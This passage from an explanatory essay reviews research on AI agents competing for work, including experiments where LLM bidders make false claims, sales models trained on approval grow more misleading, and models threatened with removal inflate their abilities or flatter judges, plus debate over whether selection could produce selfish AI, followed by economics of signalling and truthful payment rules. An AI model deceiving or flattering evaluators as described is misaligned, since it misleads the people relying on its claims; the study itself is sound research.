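In the same smaller test of ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues gave some agents a different revision prompt that told them not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation, and to win by being the best option. Gemini then won every session.

But about 40% of these agents' messages still contained a false claim, and Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after revision without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but their measure counts falsehoods. The agents were also allowed to lie, which conflicted with the advice not to. The result therefore can't show how well an honest bidder would do.

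The researchers also tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Agents that had not revised their strategy won 11% to 22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies from the prompt that encouraged deception, while Qwen won 67% of the time with its strategy from the honesty prompt. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new jobs. This is plausible, because a deceptive agent can promise whatever the client asks for in any trade, regardless of what it can really do. But the difference between 67% and 100% is three of the nine scenarios, and Qwen still won about three times as often with the strategy from the honesty prompt as with no revision.

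### What the Bidding Arena leaves out

The client in the Bidding Arena can't ask for references, set a trial task or refuse to pay for bad work. In the worked example's terms, detection is close to zero. The client is also told to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which rewards promises whether or not the bidder can keep them. This setup fairly represents a selector that has only an agent card to go on, but not one that tests candidates first. Wang found that models can also reject a praised tool that plainly can't do the job.

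GPT-4o served as both client and auditor, but human review reduces the concern this raises. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time, and their judgements of which messages were deceptive also closely matched the auditor's. People who saw only the bidders' messages would apparently have made much the same choices. A language model is also a realistic client for a market where agents hire agents, though newer models may be harder to fool than GPT-4o.

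A single revision also can't show where repeated competition would lead. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. To test that, they would have to put a few honest bidders among many deceptive ones and follow them over many rounds.

### Training on pitches that sold

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the preferences of simulated customers. The models wrote pairs of sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products, using real descriptions from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches in each pair.

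The researchers used the customers' choices to train the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. Neither method directly rewarded lying, and the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version on 1,024 new products, and how many of its pitches GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product.

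| Model and training | Win rate against untrained version | Misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |

Most pitches stayed truthful. With text feedback, Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose 14% in relative terms, but that is only about three more per 1,000 pitches. The untrained model's rate varied from 1.76% to 2.54% over three runs of the check, so the increase could be due to chance. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more, but its sales hardly changed, so its false claims apparently brought little benefit.

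El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose 6.3 points and misrepresentation rose 5.7%. With text feedback, its sales rose 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose 14.0%.

The result was clearer with a second set of simulated customers, described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personality. Training with text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation rate from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training had a higher rate than any run before it. Misrepresentation in sales rose on average for both models, both training methods and both sets of customers. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. The customers saw only the pitches, so they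 couldn't have caught this.

Results outside sales were mixed. When El and Zou trained models to write popular social media posts about news articles, text feedback raised the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, but lowered Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training on approval can also reduce falsehood, then, though it's unclear from the experiment why the two models differed.

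People, like the simulated customers, preferred Llama's pitches after training with text feedback. They chose them over the original model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The test didn't separate misleading pitches from accurate ones, so it doesn't show that people preferred the false claims. El and Zou also note that simulated customers may become more realistic as people let AI assistants shop for them. A developer could then train its sales agent against much the same models that will later judge its pitches.

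Safeguards in OpenAI's training service blocked El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, but the researchers report no comparable restriction on training models to sell.

### Removing agents that lose money

In both of those experiments, a model received information about what had won. By contrast, the agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) had no memory, no feedback and no indication that they were in a market.

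Each market had 20 agents that answered one difficult arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. If it went bankrupt, software removed it and picked one of the five most profitable agents as a parent. A language model then wrote a variation of the parent's prompt for the replacement, without being told what the market rewarded.

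One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token of output (a token is a word or part of a word), so an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens to break even. At the start, the average agent was right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens. It would have lost more than 200 units per round in either market and gone bankrupt in about five rounds. In a third, neutral condition, software replaced two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

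| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Surviving prompts in the accuracy market included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". Claude was more accurate when it wrote out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones, even though nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that used more tokens were more accurate in all three conditions, with correlations of about 0.8.

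Random removal shows the effect of rewriting without selection, which is the last term of the Price equation. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% under random removal, though with ten runs this could be chance. Rewriting may therefore account for about half of the improvement in the accuracy market. It can't explain the fall in the token market, where selection had to outweigh any tendency of rewriting to improve the prompts.

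These agents made no claims about their ability, and giving bad answers isn't the same as deception. But every agent submitted an answer in every round, even those that were nearly always wrong. A customer who looked only at the bill would have thought the token market was improving. If a registry ranked contract reviewers by price and nobody graded their summaries, it could, without any provider planning it, fill up with cheap agents that return tidy but useless work.

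In the accuracy market, the same process of removal and copying produced agents that were right 94% of the time, because wrong answers cost them money. Competition favours whatever brings in the payment, so whether it rewards deception depends on what the payer can measure. Arithmetic is unusually easy to check, since software can verify every answer with almost no effort. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and adjusted some of their settings after a pilot. They didn't test a market that charged for both tokens and mistakes, which most real buyers would want.

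### Telling agents that the loser will be removed

The threat of removal alone can change how agents present themselves. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 work on the same task over several rounds, and each model could read the others' proposals. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models in the prompt that only one agent could win and that the loser "will be removed from the platform".

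A language model scored the answers for puffery, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, which together made up an over-competition score. In some debates, a judge also commented after each round on qualities such as correctness and clarity.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
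| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Open research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Open research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Questions with a known answer: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Questions with a known answer: accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |

When models were under threat, puffery was generally the most common of the four behaviours. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 produced the most puffery. Increasing the group to ten models made little difference to the overall pattern.

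The effect was much smaller on questions with a known answer, perhaps because boasting is less useful when there is a definite answer to get right. That fits the premise that weak checks matter. Even with the judge, the score on essays stayed well above that of an ordinary debate, and on questions with a known answer the judge cut accuracy from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge's comments pushed the agents towards agreement and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need.

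Another experiment used a judge that favoured particular agents regardless of what they wrote. Flattery increased, especially from Gemini, Grok and Claude. Grok and o3 also boasted slightly more. A selector that visibly prefers certain vendors might have a similar effect on its candidates.

This experiment measures how models respond to an unusually explicit threat. An orchestrator doesn't need to tell its subagents that it will remove the losers, and one that needs accurate reports has good reason not to. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, however, not telling the agents would have made no difference, because selection worked without their knowledge.

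### Ability and deception can spread together

A market might reward both good work and misleading claims. Harris models this case by splitting a design's fitness, meaning how many copies it leaves, into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

An agent can win jobs through real capability and by deceiving the people who evaluate it. Suppose capability can win an agent up to 90 jobs and misleading claims up to 30 more. An excellent honest agent gets 90 jobs, and so does a mediocre one that wins 60 through capability and 30 through deception. An excellent agent that also deceives gets 120, so selection favours it over both.

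Harris proves that under certain conditions, the population moves towards maximum capability and maximum deception. Fitness must have a limit, and every design must have some minimum chance of leaving an exact copy that goes on copying itself unchanged. Capability and deception must also vary independently, so that being deceptive makes a design no better or worse at producing capable successors. Without the condition on exact copies, fitness can decline over time because nothing preserves the good designs.

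If the model is roughly right, competition would fill the lawyer's registry with capable agents whose claims are unreliable. That is better than a registry full of frauds, but the planner still needs accurate claims to know which contracts each agent can handle.

The result depends on deception always adding to fitness. If customers drop an agent after catching it in a lie, f_D can be negative, in which case selection works against deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling evaluators, though designs could still find ways to score well without doing the intended work. The model concerns AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. It leaves out how systems communicate with and respond to one another, so it fits a market of competing agents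 only loosely.

### Do AI systems evolve?

The researcher Dan Hendrycks argues much more broadly that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. The textbook AI Safety Book holds that AI development is likely to meet all three. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI too.

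Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle and obedient dogs, because breeders decided which animals would have puppies. Similarly, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. The philosophers call this domestication and distinguish it from the blind selection that shapes wild animals. They also note that engineers redesign systems in large, planned steps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural evolution mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

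Boudry and Friederich point out that being domesticated doesn't make something safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies may want lethal AI. The two philosophers also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they began copying themselves and competing for resources without human control.

One objection is that an AI could hide its selfishness if it understood how people were selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. For selection to build up selfishness gradually, the designers would also have to miss it or fail to act on it over many generations.

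That reply is less convincing when the trait is a misleading description. An agent card can be exaggerated without any selfish aim, and Pilgrim and colleagues' agents became nearly useless without wanting anything. Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A selector that sees only agent cards will favour agents whose cards look good, and this will select for good work only if the cards are accurate.

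*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, like Boudry and Friederich, that people select AI for being useful and that this makes it submissive and sycophantic instead of domineering. This may ease worries about a takeover but not about hiring, because an agent selected for pleasing the planner may say it can easily handle every contract.

The wider dispute continues. Boudry restated the case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between Boudry and three researchers who consider evolving AI a grave threat. The argument about deception in hiring doesn't depend on who is right. It assumes only variation, selectors that respond to presentation, some form of copying and weak checks. People can create all four conditions while remaining in control.

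Automation could still make domestication hard to distinguish from blind selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, people set the payment rule, but software decided which agents to remove and a language model wrote their replacements. A company that managed its catalogue of agents this way could stop the process at any time, but unless someone examined the agents' work, it might see only that costs were falling and have no reason to stop.

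## When a claim of ability tells the selector anything

A capability claim is informative if good candidates make it more often than poor ones. Suppose half the contract-review agents in a registry are good. If every agent claims to be reliable, the planner's estimate of the chance that a given agent is good stays at 50%. If 90% of the good agents and 30% of the poor ones make the claim, an agent that makes it has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% chance of being good. Since 1970, economists have studied what stops poor sellers from copying good ones, beginning with used cars.

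### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market in which sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Since buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low, so the cars left for sale are worse than average.

In Akerlof's main example, this destroys the market altogether. In dollar terms, each car is worth between $0 and $2,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at every other price, because the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three quarters of the price to buyers. Yet if buyers could see the quality, they and the owners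 could agree on a price for any of these cars that left both better off.

Akerlof pointed out that dishonest sellers harm the buyers they cheat and also drive out honest trade. The remedies in his paper are guarantees, brand names and licences, which all give a buyer more than the seller's word to rely on.

### Why free claims can't separate good agents from poor ones

Mittal builds a model of agent advertising on the same idea. Good agents are right 92% of the time and poor ones 55%, and each provider knows which kind it has. A selector sees only the advertisement. If half the agents are good and the advertisements reveal nothing, it expects a success rate of

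0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.735

Suppose selectors pay $1 per job for each percentage point of success they expect. They would pay $92 for an agent they knew to be good, $55 for one they knew to be poor and $73.50 for one they can't place. A poor agent that passes for a good one gains $92 − $55 = $37 per job. (Mittal's argument needs only that a better-regarded agent earns more, whether through higher fees or more work.)

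Suppose a free claim did distinguish good agents from poor ones, so that agents calling themselves "highly reliable" earned $92 and agents calling themselves "fairly reliable" earned $55. Any provider of a poor agent could then gain $37 by changing one word. Enough providers would do this that the claim would become worthless, and selectors would go back to paying $73.50 for every agent. Economists call free statements that nobody can check cheap talk. They call a stable outcome in which good and poor candidates look alike a pooling equilibrium, and one in which selectors can tell them apart a separating equilibrium. Mittal proves that free, unchecked claims can produce only pooling, assuming that every provider wants its agent to seem as reliable as possible and that a false claim has no later consequences.

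Pooling also removes the reason to build good agents. Suppose a provider could turn a poor agent into a good one for $10 per job. The improvement is worth $37 to selectors, but they can't see it, so the price stays at about $73.50. In a registry of 1,000 agents, one improved agent raises the price by less than four cents, so the provider loses almost $10 per job by investing. Every provider has the same incentive, so none invests. Selectors learn to expect 55%, the price falls to $55, and each provider earns less than the $82 it would have kept if all had invested.

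Good agents may also leave. If a provider could earn $80 per job elsewhere, perhaps from firms that test agents themselves, it would not accept $73.50. It would stay only if at least 68% of the agents in the registry were good, because the pooled price reaches $80 at that share. Once the good agents leave, the price drops to $55, and the poor ones stay as long as they can't earn more elsewhere. With many grades of quality instead of two, the best leave first, which lowers the price and drives out the next best, as in Akerlof's market.

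The argument about leaving fits agents less well than cars. An owner can sell a car only once, but a provider can offer the same agent in a registry and to private clients at the same time. The provider has to choose between them only if its capacity is limited or the registry's price doesn't cover its running costs. The argument about investment doesn't depend on either condition, so falling effort is probably the greater danger.

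### What a credential has to cost

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an employer can learn from a costly action what it can't learn from applicants' words. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but a level y of it costs weaker applicants y and stronger ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a level y* and 1 to everyone else. Weaker applicants don't get the education if 2 − y* < 1, and stronger ones do if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that educated applicants are worth 2, so it has no reason to change its policy.

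This works only because education is harder for the weaker applicants. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice. By the same reasoning, a "verified" badge that any provider can buy for a fixed fee doesn't distinguish a good agent from a poor one.

Mittal applies the idea to a credential, such as a pass in a test. Let g be the gain from being recognised as good, here $37, and let the credential cost a good candidate c_H and a poor one c_L. A good candidate gets the credential if it earns at least as much with it as without it:

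92 − c_H ≥ 55, so c_H ≤ 37

A poor candidate goes without if it earns at least as much by staying honest:

55 ≥ 92 − c_L, so c_L ≥ 37

The credential therefore separates good candidates from poor ones only if the gain from holding it, g, is at least its cost to a good candidate and at most its cost to a poor one (c_H ≤ g ≤ c_L). Suppose it costs a good candidate $20 per job and a poor one $45. A good candidate keeps $72 with the credential, compared with $55 without it. A poor candidate would keep only $47 with it, so it does better not to buy it.

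Mittal's theorem uses c for the extra cost to a poor candidate, so that c_L = c_H + c, and states the conditions as c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H. This is the same result, except that it excludes the case where a poor candidate is indifferent. The main text shortens it to c > g, which is accurate only if a good candidate gets the credential for free. In the example above, the extra cost is $25, less than the $37 gain, but the two types still separate. The short form also omits the limit on what a good candidate can pay. If the credential cost a good candidate $40 and a poor one $80, the extra cost would exceed $37, but good candidates wouldn't buy it either, because they would be paying $40 to gain $37.

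A test can create the gap in cost because a poor candidate needs more attempts to pass. Suppose the test has 20 contracts, requires 17 correct reviews and costs $200 per attempt. An agent that is right 92% of the time passes 93% of the time and spends about $215 on average. One that is right 55% of the time passes about once in 200 attempts and spends about $40,500. At $37 per job, the good agent recovers its cost after six jobs and the poor one after roughly 1,100. If selectors accept the credential for thousands of jobs, a poor agent would still gain by retaking the test until it passes, unless the tester limits the number of attempts.

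Signals can also waste money. In Spence's example, if half the applicants are of each kind and nobody studies, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, the weaker half earn 1 and the stronger half keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so both are worse off. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 wastes more money and sorts applicants no better. Similarly, a good agent in the example above keeps $72 with the credential but would have earned $73.50 in the pool. But the pool lasts only while providers keep building good agents, and without a credential they have no reason to. With one, investing in quality is profitable whenever it costs less than g − c_H, or $17 per job. A provider that spends $10 on quality then keeps $62, more than the $55 it would earn after quality had collapsed.

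Selectors may ignore even a suitable credential. If they do, no provider pays for it, and selectors never find out what they could have learned from it. It is also possible for everyone to get a credential that proves nothing. Spence found stable cases in which every applicant acquires some education because employers assume the worst of anyone without it. Mittal dismisses the case of the ignored credential, arguing that a rational selector should take the credential as proof that a candidate is good, since only a good candidate could profit from buying one. A language model that is swayed by the word "trusted" may not reason this way.

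Mittal also ran a simulation, averaged over 24 runs, in which half the providers start out with good agents. When claims are free, nearly all of them stop investing within a few rounds and reliability falls to 55%. With costly screening, reliability stays near 92% and about 58% of providers invest, as the formula predicts. But Mittal stipulated the 92% and 55% figures, and the simulation involves no language model and assumes that somebody can always tell whether an answer is right. It confirms that the algebra works as intended, but it can't show how quickly a real registry would decline or how costly its credentials would have to be.

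### When language models write the signal

A signal stops working if a new technology lets everyone send it with little effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where people apply for one-off coding jobs with a short proposal and a price. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to a particular job took time, and Galdin and Silbert assume in their model that able workers found it easier. Under that assumption, tailored proposals could act as signals in Spence's sense.

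Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to its job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Better-tailored proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less effort were on average better tailored.

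To estimate how much this mattered, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data on the earlier period, in which the correlation between proposals and estimated ability was 0.55. They simulated the same market without informative proposals, so that employers could judge workers only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation on the site. Those characteristics explained 3% of the variation in ability.

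| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs for which employers hire someone | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |

The first two figures come from the simulation and don't measure how hiring changed after ChatGPT. The simulation removes the signal completely and holds everything else fixed, including the effect of language models on workers' productivity. The changes Galdin and Silbert observed support the claim that proposals lost their value as signals, but a real market would also have had time to adapt.

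The market in the simulation gets worse but doesn't collapse. Able workers tend to charge more, so they lose work when employers can compare little except price. Employers are hardly worse off, because lower wages roughly make up for weaker workers. The lawyer can't count on a lower price to make up for weaker work, since a cheap review that misreads an indemnity could cost far more than it saves.

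A well-tailored pitch used to be a sign of a freelancer's ability, but most agents never had that signal, because a provider can have a language model tailor a pitch to every request for almost nothing. The planner therefore shouldn't count such a pitch as evidence of ability, nor should it count a sample of past work that a stronger model could have written. Under Spence's condition, better evidence is something a poor agent can't easily produce however much help it gets, such as correct answers to fresh questions that it has to answer alone.

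### Letting candidates sort themselves

In Spence's account, the informed side acts first by acquiring a signal. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) let the uninformed side move first by offering a choice of terms. Economists call this screening. In their example, insurers that can't tell careful customers from accident-prone ones offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one, and customers reveal their risk by which they choose.

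Suppose each customer has $100,000 and an accident would cost $75,000. High-risk customers have a 50% chance of an accident and low-risk customers have a 20% chance. Competing insurers sell full cover to high-risk customers for $37,500. Full cover for low-risk customers should cost $15,000, but high-risk customers would buy it too, and the insurer would lose money. Insurers therefore have to limit the cover in the cheaper policy until high-risk customers no longer prefer it to full cover at $37,500. If people's satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth, the limit is about $12,900 of cover, roughly a sixth of the possible loss.

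This sorting hurts only the low-risk customers. They go without most of the cover they would like, while high-risk customers are no better off than if low-risk customers didn't exist. Good agents likewise lose out when they have to pass test tasks that would be unnecessary if every agent were good.

Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that a single policy for everyone wouldn't last, because a rival could offer slightly less cover for less money and attract only the low-risk customers. But if few customers are high-risk (fewer than about 15% in this example), a shared policy can draw everyone away from the separate ones, and then no set of policies is stable. This result depends on what the parties know about each other's contracts. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later found that a stable outcome always exists when insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose.

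A selector could screen agents in a similar way, for example by letting them choose between a flat fee and a larger one that depends on the result. It wouldn't need to believe the agents' claims about themselves, but it would need to know roughly how good and poor agents differ to set terms that only one kind would choose.

### When silence counts against a candidate

In cheap-talk models, a speaker can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the other main approach, which assumes that a speaker can hide information but can't lie about it. Changing this assumption nearly reverses the lemons result.

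Suppose five agents have taken a trustworthy test and scored 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55, and selectors again pay $1 per point. If none publishes its score, selectors expect 75. The agents with 95 and 85 would earn more by publishing, so they do. Selectors now expect 65 from the other three, so the agent with 75 publishes. They then expect 60 from the remaining two, so the agent with 65 publishes too. Only the worst agent hasn't published, and selectors can infer that it scored 55. Economists call this unravelling.

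*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that even a seller with no rivals and no repeat customers has reason to disclose quality fully if its claims may be vague but not false. If a box can hold up to 100 apples and its label promises at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the exact number.

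Unravelling needs several conditions that a registry of agents may not meet, including that publishing and checking a score cost almost nothing. If a verified score cost $12 per job in the example above, the agents with 95 and 85 would still publish. The other three would stay silent and earn $65 each, because even the best of them, with 75, would keep only $63 after paying for verification. A selector could then infer only that a silent agent scores 75 or below, not that it is the worst.

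The provider must also know how good its agent is, and the selector must know that the provider knows. A provider that has never tested its agent has no results to publish, so its silence is weaker evidence against it. This excuse is easy to believe because the core format for agent cards has no field for a success rate. The selector also has to draw the right conclusion from missing information. Faghih and colleagues found that language models favor boasts they can't check, so a selector built on one may not count silence against a provider.

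Providers can also choose which results to publish. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar full-disclosure result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The result holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman has held something back. If the buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. A planner that reads three test scores from an agent known to have taken ten tests should therefore assume that the other seven scores are no higher than the lowest of the three.

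The planner can't make that correction without knowing how many tests the agent took. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a 5% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 on one test, but a 41% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate tests. The provider can then publish only the best result without lying about the score. Milgrom suggested treating the number of facts as something the buyer can't verify, but left that case for others to study.

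Grossman also considered qualities that are too hard to describe or check, such as how well a car is built. A seller can instead guarantee something easier to observe, for example that the car won't break down. Buyers will suspect a seller that offers less than a full guarantee, provided the chance of a breakdown depends only on the car's quality and not on how they drive it. An agent's provider could likewise offer a refund for wrong reviews, but a customer who supplied an incomplete contract might blame the agent for the result.

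### When cheap talk can be believed

Free claims that nobody can check can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to good outcomes and the view that it is never credible. Whether talk helps depends on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing.

In Mittal's model, the selector and the agent want different things, because a poor agent gains from seeming good no matter how badly it will do the work. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a speaker who wants to exaggerate only up to a point can credibly report a range in which the truth lies, but not the exact value.

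Suppose a contract-review agent is reliable up to some page limit, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The planner wants to send it contracts up to that limit. The agent wants contracts up to ten pages over the limit, because longer contracts pay more, but no longer than that, because it would have to redo failed work for free. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the maximum length the planner sets and the one that side prefers. If the planner believed exact figures, every agent would add ten pages to its limit, so the planner can't trust exact figures.

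Agents can have reason to report their limits truthfully when they choose only between "short" and "long". If "short" means a limit below 30 pages and "long" means a limit above it, the planner sends contracts of up to 15 pages to agents that say "short" and up to 65 pages to those that say "long", the middle of each range. An agent whose true limit is 30 wants contracts of up to 40 pages, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two words. Agents with lower limits prefer to say "short" and those with higher limits prefer to say "long", so all of them tell the truth.

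The closer the two sides' interests are, the more detail the planner can learn from the agent's claims. If the agent wanted only two extra pages, it could credibly use up to five ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, the planner could learn nothing from its claims. These numbers apply when the planner knows how much the agent wants to exaggerate. It may not know this about a stranger, which is a reason to trust claims more in a closed pool.

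An agent may also be more honest about which work suits it than about how good it is. Suppose an agent uses fewer tokens to review English contracts than French ones, earns the same fee for each, and has as much work as it can handle. It gains by saying it prefers English contracts. The planner can believe that statement while ignoring the agent's claim to be the best reviewer in the registry.

Buyers can use cheap talk too. In *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, Horton, Johari and Kircher (2024) modelled employers that tell job-seekers how much they are willing to pay for higher ability. Employers have a reason to be honest because exaggerating attracts applicants who ask for higher wages. Under certain conditions, the messages help workers find suitable jobs. A planner could state whether a task needs a careful, expensive agent or a quicker, cheaper one. If agents raised their prices in response,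 the planner would lose by overstating its needs.

How much an agent wants to exaggerate can vary. In the page-limit example, it depends on the fee for longer contracts and the cost of redoing failed work. If the planner paid less for extra pages or made failures more expensive, the agent would want fewer contracts beyond its limit, and the planner could believe more of what it said.

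## Payment rules that make honest reports pay

The way a planner pays an agent affects how much the agent gains by exaggerating. Economists call a set of rules a mechanism if it uses participants' reports, such as each candidate's cost and chance of success, to determine who gets the job and who pays whom. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting what it truly believes. The strictest definition requires honesty to be best whatever the other participants report, so a candidate doesn't need to guess what its rivals will say. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) uses this definition for ordinary auctions.

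### Auctions for costs

Suppose every agent would do a contract review correctly, and only their costs are private. The review would cost agent A $30 and agent B $10. The planner asks both for their costs, hires the cheaper one and pays it the other's figure, so B gets $30 and makes a profit of $20. This is a second-price auction in which the lowest bid wins. B can't raise its pay by reporting a higher cost, because A's report sets the price, and if B reported more than $30 it would lose the job. A could win only by reporting less than $10, and it would then get $10 for work that costs it $30. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to many jobs and bidders.

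Suppose a correct review is worth $100 to the lawyer and a wrong one is worth nothing. A is right 90% of the time and B 60%, and A spends $30 and B $10 whether or not the review is correct. Hiring A yields 0.9 × $100 − $30 = $60 on average, and hiring B yields 0.6 × $100 − $10 = $50. The auction still hires B because it selects on cost alone.

The planner could also ask for each agent's chance of success and hire the one with the higher expected value after costs. It could then pay the winner its reported expected value before costs, minus the runner-up's expected value after costs. If both are honest, A gets $90 − $50 = $40 and makes a profit of $10. But if B claims to be right every time, its expected value after costs appears to be $90, so it wins and collects $100 − $60 = $40 for work that costs it $10.

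Ramchurn and colleagues show the same failure with a film company that needs images rendered. A contractor that succeeds half the time claims it is certain to succeed, and gets 180 for a job that costs it 100. Reporting a higher chance of success makes a candidate more likely to win and raises its pay without changing its costs, so every candidate does best to claim 100%. A 2004 mechanism by some of these researchers also gave agents a strong incentive to overstate their chances.

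### Paying by result

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, solved the problem by making the payment depend on whether the work succeeds. The planner still hires the agent with the highest reported value after costs. Once the result is known, it pays

payment = realised value − welfare available without the winner

where welfare means expected value minus cost. With A hired, the welfare available without it is the $50 that B would have yielded. With B hired, it is A's $60.

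| | A is honest and wins | B claims 95% and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after a correct review | $100 − $50 = $50 | $100 − $60 = $40 |
| Payment after a wrong review | −$50 | −$60 |
| Average payment | $40 | $0 |
| Cost of the work | $30 | $10 |
| Average profit | $10 | −$10 |

A negative payment means the agent owes the planner money. B's claim of 95% wins it the job, but B succeeds only 60% of the time, so it loses $10 on average. If B had honestly reported 60%, it would not have won the job and would have broken even.

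The rule in effect sells the job to the winner, which keeps the value it produces and pays a fixed fee equal to the value of the best alternative. The winner's report doesn't affect that fee. The winner's average profit is its own true welfare minus the runner-up's, which is positive only if it was the best choice. Agents therefore have no reason to misreport their costs either. When A wins, the lawyer ends up with $50 whether the review is right or wrong, because A bears all the risk.

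A gains $20 from a correct review and loses $80 from a wrong one, so the risk might lead a small provider to turn down the job even though it pays on average. Under this rule, an honest report never earns less on average than a false one, but it doesn't always earn more. If A claimed 99% instead of 90%, it would still win, pay the same fee and earn the same average profit.

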